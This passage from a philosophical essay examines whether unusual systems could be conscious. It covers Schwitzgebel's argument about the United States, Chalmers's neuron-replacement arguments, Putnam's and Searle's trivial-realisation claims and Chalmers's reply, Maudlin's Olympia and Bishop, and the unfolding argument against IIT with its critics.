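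Schwitzgebel addresses materialists who hold that experience depends entirely on how matter is organised. He argues that they should accept that both alien species are conscious unless they can explain why consciousness requires earthly biology. If they accept this, they should also accept that a system can be conscious even if there are gaps between its parts or its parts have nervous systems of their own. Most materialists also accept that rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require great intelligence. A scattered and fairly stupid system made of living creatures could therefore be conscious, and Schwitzgebel thinks the United States is such a system. He means the concrete object that has people as parts, and its stream of experience would be over and above theirs.

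Unlike Block's China, the United States exists, so we can ask whether it has the features materialists usually mention. It pursues goals and responds to threats, and its army goes around mountains. It monitors itself through the census. It represents itself to other countries and reports some of its internal states, such as who won the last election, though not others, such as how many foreign spies work in the CIA. It has a long history that connects its representations to the things they are about.

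It also exchanges a great deal of information. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, each eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells, and Schwitzgebel supposes that 1/300 of what those cells receive counts as information from other people:

3 × 10^8 × 10^8 × 1/300 = 10^14.

The 1/300 figure is a guess, and much of what it covers may be the sight of walls and furniture that other people made, which is a weak form of communication. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. A mouse has fewer than 10^8 neurons, so at 10^3 connections each it has fewer than 10^11 connections. His estimate could therefore be a thousand times too high and the country would still match a mouse.

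Schwitzgebel answers four objections, one of which he takes from the philosopher Andy Clark's published work and three from letters by other philosophers:

- **Synchrony.** Clark argued that consciousness requires fast, high-bandwidth synchrony between neurons, which the United States lacks. Schwitzgebel replies that, as a universal rule, this would exclude a planet-sized alien that thinks slowly, however much it resembled us in other ways.
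- **Borrowed meaning.** Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others, as a thermometer's reading depends on the people who use it. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the country and not outside users, just as the insects are parts of an anthead.
- **Usefulness.** Daniel Dennett thought it misleading to call something conscious whose behaviour is so poor and whose architecture is so unlike ours. Schwitzgebel replies that the country does more than any person does, and that we needn't assume its anger feels like ours.
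- **Clever parts.** David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the country's abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. A mammoth steered by two people chatting in its hump would be an extreme case. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely by itself and then inform the rest of the brain.

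Chalmers's suggestion looks the most promising, because researchers could investigate how much of an ability survives when the parts work alone. An official cut off from everyone else can still draft a resolution, but a single neuron can't recognise a snake. The rabbit's whole visual system perhaps could, though, so the objection needs a principled way to decide what counts as a part.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a principle for avoiding the conclusion. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, doubts that the principle rules out consciousness in all actual groups. He also objects that it is ad hoc and makes a group's consciousness depend on structural details inside its individual members.

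Schwitzgebel's argument is weakest in its criterion for consciousness, which is a broad list of features. He says he tried to apply four detailed theories but found the assessment too complex to include. A theorist can therefore accept that the United States processes information and monitors itself, and still ask whether it does so in the way a particular theory requires. Schwitzgebel claims only that the country is probably conscious if materialism is true. He isn't sure whether he has given a reason to believe it, a challenge to find a better criterion, or a reason to distrust universal theories of mind.

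### Replacing neurons one at a time

Block said we have no independent reason to believe his strange systems are conscious, and Chalmers tries to provide one. He defends a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experience. He defines a system's organisation by how many parts it has, which states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably enough for a brain.

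He offers this as a law of nature and grants that we can coherently imagine exceptions. He could therefore agree with Block that pain is not identical to a functional state, but he would have to deny that an actual duplicate might feel nothing.

Suppose that the principle is false and that Robot, a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, has no experience. Now replace Chalmers's neurons with chips one at a time. Each chip takes in the electrical and chemical signals its neuron took in and sends out what the neuron would have sent. When two neighbouring neurons have both gone, their chips connect directly. At the end of the series we have a copy of Robot. The argument has four premises:

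1. If a duplicate could lack experience, a series like this one, with the same organisation throughout, would connect it to a conscious person.
2. Along the series, experience would either stop suddenly or fade.
3. It would not stop suddenly.
4. It would not fade.

It follows that the duplicate does not lack experience.

One objection to the gradual replacement argument is that no chip may be able to do everything a neuron does. Chalmers replies that in that case there is no silicon duplicate for his principle of organisational invariance to apply to. This protects the principle but makes it less useful. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that it is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar materials can realise the organisation that consciousness requires. Under such laws, the principle would be true, but no crowd or computer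 would be conscious.

Chalmers pictures fading as a loss of quality, in which bright red turns to tepid pink. But an experience of pink is still fully an experience. A system halfway along the series might instead be a borderline case, neither clearly having experience nor clearly lacking it, just as some piles of sand are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not. Chalmers denies that he has overlooked such a continuum, and says he rejects the intermediate cases for a separate reason, which is that the person in the middle would be wrong about their own experience. This is less obvious if that person has no definite experience to be wrong about.

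If experience stopped suddenly at one step, swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could turn a whole field of experience on or off. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law contains a jump like that. But anyone who thinks experience is either wholly present or wholly absent already needs a sharp line somewhere in the growth of an embryo. A defender of IIT must also accept sudden changes if Schwitzgebel is right about the election. Accepting one more jump would add little difficulty for these opponents.

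Chalmers doubts that experience would fade along the series. If it did, a person halfway along, whom he calls Joe, could exclaim over the bright red uniforms at a basketball game and complain about the noise while seeing only faint pink and hearing a distant rumble. Joe would be rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because rational beings can generally judge their own experiences when nothing distracts them.

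In John Searle's version of the case, the patient knows he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient could not form this new belief, since every part of him still works as it did before. Joe also differs from blind patients who insist that they can see, because their reasoning is impaired and his is not.

These are good answers, but a more basic worry remains. All our evidence that rational beings judge their experiences correctly comes from beings with ordinary brains. An opponent already disbelieves Robot, who reasons as well as anyone and also reports bright red. Joe's reports come from the same organisation, so the opponent can doubt them too. Chalmers can reply that Joe is conscious and so could judge his experience correctly, whereas in Robot there is nobody to be wrong. But if that organisation can produce reports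 of bright red with no experience at all, it is less surprising that it produces them with faint experience. Chalmers calls his argument a case for plausibility, not a proof.

### Switching between two circuits

Chalmers's second argument also covers duplicates that have a different kind of experience. Suppose he sees red where his silicon duplicate sees blue, and we divide the replacement series between them into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, although they differ in only a tenth of their material. We then build the silicon version of that tenth and install it in the earlier system as a backup, with a switch. Each time someone flips the switch, an apple on the desk changes colour in the person's experience. But the organisation stays the same, so the person never looks surprised or says that anything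 has changed.

The argument depends on three premises, one of which is that some small replacement makes a noticeable difference to experience. An opponent could say that experience changes only in slight steps, and Chalmers accepts that he can't rule out very mild differences, such as one between two close shades of red. Replacing more of the brain at each stage would not help him much, because if half the brain were switched, one might reasonably say that a new person had appeared, who would have no change to notice.

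Another premise is that the switch gives the person the same experience as the system further along the series. The two differ only in a disconnected circuit and their histories. Someone who thinks a system's past helps determine its present experience can reject this premise. Chalmers concedes this, but finds the view implausible.

The remaining premise is that a rational person who is paying attention would notice such a large change. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, accuse the argument of equivocation, and "notice" does have two readings. If it means forming a new judgement, the person notices nothing, because their organisation stays the same, but an opponent can accept that. If it means feeling a difference, the opponent will say that the person does feel one but fails to judge that they do. Chalmers needs the further claim that experience and judgement cannot diverge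 this much.

Chalmers supports this claim by observing that the molecules in our brains change all the time. If the material mattered, our experiences might be switching now without our noticing. An opponent can reply that a neuron with new molecules is still a neuron, whereas a chip is not. Chalmers thinks any line between neurons and chips would be arbitrary, but a theorist who identifies experience with a biological process has a reason to draw one.

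### From chips to crowds

The same series could use people instead of chips. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person, or a normal-sized one with a radio, until the result is much like Block's population. The people could then take on each other's tasks and keep written records, until one person with many notes did all the work. He concludes that the whole system would be conscious at every stage, though the person doing the work would not have its experiences. Part of a crowd would be too slow to switch directly into a living head, so Chalmers suggests using a sped-up or slowed-down version of the system.

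These replacements lead to a system with one person per neuron, the case where Block's own intuition had faltered. They don't lead in any obvious way to his original design, with one person per square of a table, because no square does the work of any neuron. They also don't lead to Schwitzgebel's country or the eight-neuron workspace, since neither matches any known conscious being part for part. A theorist can therefore accept Chalmers's whole argument and still deny that the country or the workspace is conscious. Chalmers leaves open which kinds of organisation produce experience, which is what a criterion is supposed to specify.

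## Deciding whether a physical system realises the organisation

Chalmers's replacement series began with a living brain, which plainly has the right organisation. Most claims about realisation have no such starting point. They rest on a correspondence between the states of a system and the states in a table, which may be so loose that anything would satisfy it. In that case, a functional criterion makes almost everything conscious, including rocks. The critic would not need to build a network, because every S would have F.

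### A rock that runs any program

Putnam, whose tables had introduced functionalism, later argued that realisation is this easy. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton without inputs. Such an automaton has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state from the present state alone. Chalmers sets out the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

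The proof needs a physical premise, which is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam's reason is that radiation from natural clocks reaches every such object and keeps changing it. Consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:04, and an automaton in which A leads to B and B leads back to A. Let s1 be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. These sets don't overlap, so we can define

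a = s1 or s3

b = s2 or s4.

Over four minutes, the rock passes through the physical states s1, s2, s3 and s4. If we group s1 and s3 as a, and s2 and s4 as b, and let a stand for A and b for B, the rock has gone through the run A, B, A, B. The same four minutes also fit an automaton that cycles through three states. If we instead group s1 and s4 as a, and let s2 be b and s3 be c, the run is A, B, C, A. This method works for any state table without inputs and for any length of time.

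Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1 or s3" is not a real physical state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude it. Functionalists would also find it awkward to ban states defined with "or", since pain in octopuses and pain in mammals may have nothing physical in common except that both are on such a list.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion without a proof. He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same form as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

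Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that we define a computer by its 0s and 1s, which are labels that somebody assigns to physical states, whereas we define a carburettor by its physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. He concluded that no physical fact about a brain could make it a computer.

### What would have happened otherwise

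Chalmers replies that the rock matches the automaton's history but not its table. Under the table, A must reliably lead to B, however the system got into A. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:01, it might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam had argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he assumed that we already know how the surroundings will affect the rock during that next minute. The table may also contain states that a particular run never reaches. If C leads to D in the table, the rock must have a state that corresponds to C and would have led to one that corresponds to D.

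These faults are easy to repair. Chalmers shows that a system realises every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock, meaning a part that goes reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays as it is set. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the run that actually happens. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and further settings cover any remaining states. Putnam's result therefore still holds almost unchanged. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because their states only follow each other in a line, as the frames in a videotape of someone's life do.

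Inputs make realisation harder. The turnstile from earlier starts locked, a coin unlocks it, a push locks it again, and another coin unlocks it. We can match this sequence by labelling the rock's s1 and s3 "locked" and its s2 and s4 "unlocked". But if somebody had pushed first, the turnstile would have stayed locked, while the rock would still have moved on to s2, which we labelled "unlocked".

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, that any system with the right input-output behaviour realises every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers also finds a mistake in this argument, and again repairs it. He supposes that the system keeps a record of its inputs, so that every possible history leaves it in a different state. We can then label each record with the state the automaton would be in after that history.

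Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Oddly, the first machine realises the second if it has a dial and a record of its inputs, even though it never calculates anything. Functionalism would then be close to behaviourism, since two people who behaved alike in all circumstances would also have to be mentally alike if each carried a video camera and a dial.

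### Ten parts and 1,024 states

Chalmers attributes the problem to treating a system's whole state as a single item. He proposes a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each part. A table gives each part's next value for every combination of present values and inputs. To realise the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part. Every combination, including those that never occur, must also be one that would reliably cause the next values listed in the table. Keeping a record of inputs in each part no longer helps. A part that only adds the latest input to its own record changes independently of the other parts, but the table usually makes its next value depend on them.

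Ten parts that can each be on or off have 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. Each of these needs the right successor out of 1,024 candidates. A run through four states shows only three of the transitions. If the successors were random, the chance that all 1,024 were right would be

(1/1,024)^1,024, or about 1 in 10^3,082.

Each extra part multiplies the number of states by the number of values that part can take. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) gives the example of an automaton with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values. It has 10^1,000 states, so at least that many transitions must hold for a physical system to realise it.

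The chance of 1 in 10^3,082 is for one mapping. A critic may try many, but this freedom helps less than it seems to. Suppose that each of ten regions in a rock has 100 physical states, and that the critic can label each state "on" or "off". The critic chooses 1,000 labels, but the regions together can be in 100^10 = 10^20 combinations of states, and the labels have to give the right successor for all of them. The imbalance grows with the number of states per region.

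This also weakens Searle's deeper complaint. Somebody has to choose the labels, but whether any set of labels would pass doesn't depend on that choice. Chalmers accepts that one machine realises many automata and that we pick which one to talk about. That is compatible with a functional criterion, which requires only that there be a fact about whether a given organisation is present. Functional organisation is also a pattern of causes, and we can describe a turnstile's causes without mentioning symbols.

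### What the reply leaves open

A strange system can still satisfy the conditions. Suppose it has three parts, and at every step each part stores a copy of what all three contained, plus the latest input. Each part then holds a record of the system's whole history, which the critic can label to fit any table. But each part triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times larger. Chalmers thinks such a system should not count as a realisation even if it were possible. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but does not define "uniform" exactly. The lack of a definition matters mainly to theorists whose criterion is meant to hold in every possible world.

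The conditions may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a value from one location to another as space becomes free, so the value has no region of its own. But we cannot simply drop the requirement of separate regions, because then any system that realised the simpler automaton, with its undivided states, would also realise the one with parts.

Miłkowski (2011) objects that the formalism is too narrow for cognitive science and leaves out properties such as timing. A theorist could exclude Block's slow population of China by making timing part of the organisation, but would then have to explain why experience depends on speed.

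### Maudlin's idle machinery

The reply to Putnam depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already argued that such facts cannot affect experience. He gives no weight to the intuition that water pipes or beer cans can't be conscious, since he finds it equally mysterious that neurons can. He asks how little a machine could do and still run a program.

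Maudlin's target is the view that running the right program is enough to produce an experience, such as a toothache, and that nothing can have the experience without performing some nontrivial computation. He adds the premise that a system's experience during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period, and argues that these claims are inconsistent.

Suppose a clockwork machine called Klara runs the program. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty, which it reads, fills and drains according to its table. Maudlin records one run and rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. Where Klara returns to a trough, he puts a second one in the later position and joins the two with a pipe. A simple arm can now repeat the run by moving from left to right, filling some troughs and draining others. The arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained,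 so it computes nothing of interest.

Maudlin then puts a float in every trough and chains each float to a separate copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy still in the state Klara had reached at that point in the recorded run. If a trough ever has the wrong contents, its float moves and the chain pulls out the block, so that copy takes over and the arm stops. The whole device, which he calls Olympia, now does what the program requires for any contents of the troughs, which the arm alone could not do, and it therefore runs the program. But on the recorded run no float moves, and all the copies stay idle.

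According to the program theorist, Olympia has a toothache on this run and the arm alone does not, even though the activity is the same in both cases. Maudlin then hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. The gears would now jam if the wooden block came out, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and on the theorist's view the toothache should vanish. It should also vanish if the chains slowly rusted until they would break when pulled, even though nobody pulls them.

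Maudlin argues that activity is not different just because different things would have happened in other circumstances. If we remove some pins that the ball in a pinball machine never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although it would have gone elsewhere after a different push. He says that, similarly, if two recordings of a brain showed every neuron firing in exactly the same pattern, we would infer the same experience, and would not worry that somebody had cut an unused synapse between the recordings.

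### Bishop's return to Putnam

Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, combines this idea with Putnam's argument about the rock. He begins with a wheel that Turing described, which clicks through three positions unless somebody applies a brake. If the brake is known to be off, the wheel's branching state table reduces to a single sequence: 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A counter running from 1 to 6 goes through the same sequence if 1 and 4 stand for the first position, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3 and 6 for the third. A robot that supposedly has experiences because of its program also goes through a single sequence of states over a fixed period with known inputs, and Putnam's method lets us find that sequence in any open system. If going through those states makes the robot conscious, it makes the rock conscious too.

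Chalmers objected in discussion that the rock lacks the robot's sensitivity to other inputs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds with a series of small changes like Chalmers's own. The robot looks at a red square throughout, and we delete the branches its program doesn't take, one at a time, until only the single line of states it goes through remains. None of the deleted branches would have run, so it is hard to see how any deletion could dim the robot's experience.

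Chalmers's series keeps the organisation fixed and changes the material, while Bishop's changes the organisation at every step. A functionalist therefore has no reason to expect experience to survive Bishop's changes. Branches that never run are still part of the robot's physical structure, so experience could depend on them physically, though Bishop thinks any such dependence would have to be non-physical.

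Bishop also argues that insensitivity to input is harmless. If a fault kept the robot's image memory showing red, the robot would go on reporting red whatever was in front of it, perhaps like a person hallucinating. This is true but doesn't help him much, because deleting the branches also removes the program's sensitivity to the image memory itself. The faulty robot's program would still respond differently if the image memory changed, so we can treat that memory as the input. Chalmers says the same of people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would still respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or visual cortex.

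### How functionalists can answer

One functionalist answer to Olympia is that she doesn't compute at all. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that the input to a computation must be an active cause of what happens, and Olympia's arm would sweep along its path without any help from the water. This seems right about the arm, but the water in a full trough does hold the float up, and the theorist has to explain why the water isn't an active enough cause.

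Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, accuses Maudlin of misunderstanding the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Using this distinction, a theorist could say that experience depends on the steps actually taken and not on the idle copies. But the arm takes the same steps on the troughs when the copies are absent, so the theorist still needs a reason to deny that it is computing in that case.

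A functionalist can also reject Maudlin's premise about timing and accept that unused structure matters. Chalmers leans this way when he says that cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way, though he leaves a full treatment of Maudlin for later. This position is consistent, but it implies that a piece of metal can stop a pain without touching anything. It is easier to accept that unused structure matters to intelligence, which is partly a capacity, than to a pain that someone is having now.

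The best answer is to require that causal links between the parts operate during the run. Maudlin leaves room for this, since he allows that silicon or hydraulic brains may be conscious because one part actually sends a signal to the next. Under this criterion, the idle copies and the metal between their gears contribute nothing. The rock also fails, since its being in s1 in one minute does not cause it to be in s2 in the next if its surroundings contribute much to the change. Some hard cases remain. For example, when a neuron's silence keeps another neuron silent, it is unclear whether any link is operating.

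### Testing a claimed realisation

These arguments suggest four checks on anyone who says that a system realises an organisation:

1. Fix the mapping before the run, so that nobody can fit the labels to what happened.
2. Change the inputs, put the system into states it would not have reached, and see whether each transition still holds.
3. Find a separate region for each part, and change one part while leaving the others alone.
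4. Check that the parts act on each other during the run, through the same kind of mechanism each time.

The first check is the weakest. Douglas Hofstadter objected that mappings like Putnam's can be made only after the event, and Bishop replied that the robot could repeat its run with the same inputs, so the mapping would exist before the second run. A counter would therefore pass the first check, but it fails the second as soon as the inputs vary. A machine with a dial and a record of its inputs can pass the second check but fails the third, and Olympia fails the fourth.

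The pair of neurons that excite each other passes all of these tests. It has four states. If both neurons are silent, they stay silent, and if both fire, both fire again. If only one fires, the other fires next. An experimenter could confirm every transition by stimulating the neurons, and the signals do cross from one cell to the other. The three synchronised neurons have eight states. The five-neuron workspace has 32 states and four combinations of lights, and its threshold rules determine all 128 transitions.

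A network that passes the test has the organisation its builder describes, but that organisation may not be what the theorist meant. The pair of neurons, however, does have feedback in any ordinary sense of the word. A theorist who says feedback is enough for consciousness can dismiss the rock but still needs another answer to the two neurons.

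## Keeping the behaviour and changing the causal structure

Rewired brains raise a different problem from the two-neuron case for a theorist who ties consciousness to feedback. A critic imagines replacing a brain's feedback connections with wiring that has no feedback, while everything the person says and does stays the same. The theorist must then either call the rewired system unconscious, although it describes its experiences exactly as we describe ours, or concede that consciousness doesn't need feedback.

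Putnam used multiple realisation against theorists who tied pain to one kind of tissue, and Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) applied it in *The Unfolding Argument* to theories that tie consciousness to one kind of causal structure. Their main targets were IIT and recurrent processing theory, whose proponents claim that a certain structure is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. According to their summary of IIT, Φ is above zero in every system with feedback and zero in every feedforward system, so feedforward systems are never conscious.

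### Four premises

To unfold a network is to replace it with a loop-free one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The unfolding argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which researchers base on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
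3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

Doerig and colleagues treat every experiment as an input-output function. In a masking experiment, for example, one image follows another so quickly that people fail to see the first. The images are the inputs, and the button the person presses is the output. Stimulating the brain through electrodes only adds another input.

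The premise about brain activity rules out looking inside both systems and counting the one with feedback as conscious, as a supporter of Lamme's theory might propose. Researchers took feedback to be a sign of consciousness only because it accompanied certain reports, and here both systems give the same reports.

Doerig and colleagues therefore conclude that such theories are either false or outside science. If the unfolded network is conscious, the theory is false. If the theorist insists that it is unconscious, no experiment can support the claim, and the only reason to believe it is the theory itself.

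They also imagine surgeons replacing the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the patient still says that she enjoys the sound of the rain. Unlike Chalmers's chips, which kept the organisation the same, the implant preserves only the inputs and outputs of the part it replaces. Someone who accepts Chalmers's argument can therefore still doubt that the patient hears anything.

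### A parity counter without its loop

A small example shows how unfolding works. Consider a unit that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It receives one bit at each step, and its state s starts at 0. The rule is

new s = 1 if the old s and the new bit differ, otherwise 0.

If the bits are 1, 0, 1, the state goes 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means that the number of 1s so far is even. The unit needs a connection to itself, because its new state depends on its old one.

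For three steps, three copies of the unit can produce the same outputs without a loop. Copy A passes on each new bit unchanged. Copy B compares the new bit with A's last result, and copy C compares the new bit with B's last result. We read A at step 1, B at step 2 and C at step 3. With the bits 1, 0, 1, we read 1 from A, 1 from B and 0 from C, as we did from the looped unit. The two systems also agree on the other seven sequences of three bits. Signals pass only from A to B and from B to C, so no copy affects itself.

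A single threshold neuron can't compare two bits in this way, but three neurons can. One fires if either the old state or the new bit is 1, and another fires only if both are. The last fires if the "either" neuron has fired and the "both" neuron hasn't. It sends its result back to the other two, which gives the network two stages with feedback between them, as Lamme's theory requires. Three copies of the network without the feedback have nine neurons. If feedback is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, the three neurons are conscious and the nine are not, though both networks give the same answers.

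### How far unfolding can go

The three copies work for only three steps. A fourth bit needs a fourth copy, whereas the looped unit can run indefinitely. In general, this method turns n neurons running for T steps into n × T neurons. A brain of 10^11 neurons that changed state every millisecond would need 3.6 million copies, or 3.6 × 10^17 neurons, for an hour-long experiment.

A feedforward network could run for longer if it kept the most recent bits in a chain of delays. But it would lose each bit at the end of the chain, and parity depends on every bit since the start. So no finite feedforward network can match the looped unit indefinitely. The premise that every recurrent system has a feedforward equivalent is therefore too strong, and Usher and colleagues reject it. But every experiment ends, so a critic can restrict the premise to a fixed period and still make the argument.

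Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones, and they use this to explain the evidence for IIT. A brain has to fit inside a skull and save energy, and recurrent wiring helps with both. An awake brain may have a high Φ because integrating information is efficient. Measures related to Φ could then distinguish waking people from people in a coma even if Φ doesn't make anyone conscious. This is a plausible alternative to IIT's explanation, and it doesn't require anyone to build an unfolded brain.

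In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) also defended a version of the argument that doesn't use unfolding. As Usher and colleagues describe it, a computer simulates a real brain and controls a robot that behaves like the brain's owner. A computer has memory and can run the same circuits repeatedly, so it doesn't need a new copy of the brain for every millisecond.

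### Adding a loop that changes nothing

The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose a feedforward network computes F(x) in two stages, first a(x) and then b(a(x)). Doerig and colleagues insert a recurrent device with a very high Φ between the stages. The device applies some reversible function g, and a further feedforward network undoes it:

b(g⁻¹(g(a(x)))) = b(a(x)) = F(x).

The behaviour stays the same, but the network now contains a part with arbitrarily high Φ. This part could even have the structure that constitutes the smell of ham according to IIT, in which case the theory implies that the system would smell ham while reporting that it saw a cat.

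A proponent of IIT can question whether this is a false report, because only the inserted part would be conscious and the unconscious machinery around it would produce the words. A person sitting inside a talking machine and passing on its signals might smell ham while the machine talked about a cat, and nobody would say that the person had misreported anything. The example still shows that IIT's proponents can't infer a system's experience from its behaviour alone, and they accept this.

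### Whether experience counts as evidence

In *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020), Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun argued that science has evidence of consciousness besides outputs, because each of us has our own experience. Niccolò Negro and Albantakis made the same reply, and Usher and colleagues develop it. If you show an unmasked picture to someone who is awake and paying attention, you can infer, before they say or do anything, that they see it, because you know that you would see it in their place.

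On this view, reports are evidence only if we have no reason to think that the speaker is hiding something, the pathways from experience to speech are intact, and the speaker resembles us in brain structure and information processing. An unfolded robot doesn't meet the last condition, so its report isn't as good evidence as the same report from a person.

This seems right, since nobody thinks a recording of "I see red" is as good as a person saying it. But the robot differs from us in many ways, and a theorist needs a reason to think the difference in feedback matters. Usher and colleagues point to the human cerebellum, whose processing is largely feedforward and which seems to have no particular role in consciousness. They also propose that researchers use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in one brain area, either in volunteers or in themselves, and find out whether experience changes.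 The researchers wouldn't have to assume the theory to interpret the result.

The experiment can't settle this dispute, although it isn't circular. Disrupting feedback also disrupts whatever function the feedback served, so a functionalist would expect experience to change too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to replace the feedback with feedforward circuits that performed the same function. The volunteer would then report no change, and a researcher who had the operation herself would write the same notes as before. Usher and colleagues answer this objection by saying that the experiment can still test what human consciousness requires, as long as nobody extends the result to robots. But a person with a feedforward implant is still human, so limiting the theory to humans doesn't obviously exclude this case.

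In 2022, Herzog and colleagues replied that the appeal to experience undermines IIT. They argue that if a system can have any level or content of consciousness while giving the same reports, consciousness has no effect on what anyone says. In that case, we can't trust reports of experience, including those from which IIT's proponents drew their axioms.

That conclusion is premature, because IIT's proponents can hold that reports track experience in ordinary brains but not in specially built systems. Similarly, a fake thermometer that always read 20 degrees wouldn't give us a reason to distrust ordinary thermometers. IIT's proponents still need to explain why reports and experience go together in us, since nobody can check a report against the experience itself the way we can check a thermometer against other instruments.

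### Block's lookup table

Usher and colleagues also argue that the unfolding argument proves too much, because a similar argument would rule out the functional theories that Doerig and colleagues want to keep. Their example is Blockhead, a machine that Block described in 1981. It carries on a conversation by searching an enormous table that pairs things people might say with suitable replies. Its answers are as sensible as a person's, but it never draws an inference or tries to remember anything.

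We can build a Blockhead for parity as a table in which each row gives the right answer for one sequence of bits. The table has eight rows for three bits and more than a billion for 30 bits, whereas the unfolded network for 30 bits has 30 copies. The table also does less than the unfolded network, because it only finds the right row, while the network works out each answer from the one before.

Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on what it does or would do in circumstances that never arise. Most functionalists agree, since Blockhead lacks the internal states that their definitions require. They can deny that Blockhead is conscious for the same reason, whatever it says.

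Usher and colleagues make a parallel argument about algorithms. Every input-output function can result from many algorithms. A trivial way to get a new one is to add 5 to the input, subtract 5 and then proceed as before. If experiments can rely only on inputs and outputs, they can't distinguish these algorithms any more than they can distinguish two kinds of wiring. A theory that ties consciousness to an algorithm would then be false or unscientific too. But cognitive scientists have made progress in working out which algorithms people use, so at least one of the premises must be wrong.

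Doerig and colleagues had argued that functional theories were safe from their argument, and they sketched a feedforward workspace to show why. Each layer copies its contents to the next, and other processes can read them at any layer. This network does broadcast information, although a module that receives a broadcast has to be a later copy rather than the module that sent the information. They add that if global workspace theorists insist on recurrence itself, their theory becomes a causal structure theory and the argument applies to it.

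A lookup table is harder to accommodate. According to Usher and colleagues, Herzog and colleagues replied in 2022 that a table also realises a global workspace if the workspace is defined functionally, and that no theorem proves that the same behaviour can occur both with and without a workspace. But in a table that gave the limb movements of the eight-neuron workspace for every possible history of the lights, nothing would compete for entry, and no part would hold the winner while other parts read it. If this table counts as a workspace, the word means only that a system behaves in a certain way. Albantakis asks which behaviours would show that a table contains a workspace, and nobody has a principled answer.

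### Substituting one system for another

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, traced the problem to the way researchers test theories of consciousness. A test produces a set of data, o. The theorist uses data about the inside of the system, such as a brain scan, to predict a range of experiences, pred(o). The experimenter uses reports or other behaviour to infer an experience, inf(o). The theory fails the test if

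inf(o) is not in pred(o).

Suppose that two systems give the same report, but the theorist's predictions for them don't overlap. The experimenter infers the same experience from both reports. That experience can't be in both predictions, so the theory fails for at least one of the systems. Kleiner and Hoel call the change from one system to the other a substitution. Unfolding is one example, and replacing a brain with a universal computer that gives the same responses is another.

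If the internal data can vary freely while the reports stay the same, there is a substitution for every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel prove that either every inference from a report is then wrong or the theory is already false. They assume only that the theory is minimally informative, which means roughly that it doesn't make the same prediction for everything.

The proof is valid, but "every inference is wrong" is easy to misread. For each report, the proof provides at least one system for which the prediction and the inference disagree, but it doesn't show that the inference is wrong for every system that gives the report. A proponent of IIT can therefore say that "I see red" is true when a person says it and false when an unfolded robot does. Kleiner and Hoel object to trusting only human reports, because the behaviour of an octopus would then be no evidence. But we can give a report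 less weight the more the speaker differs from us, without ignoring it altogether.

Their other main result is that experiments can't test a theory whose predictions are determined by the subject's reports, because no possible data could conflict with it. Behaviourism is the clearest case. If being conscious just is behaving in a certain way, no experiment could find one without the other.

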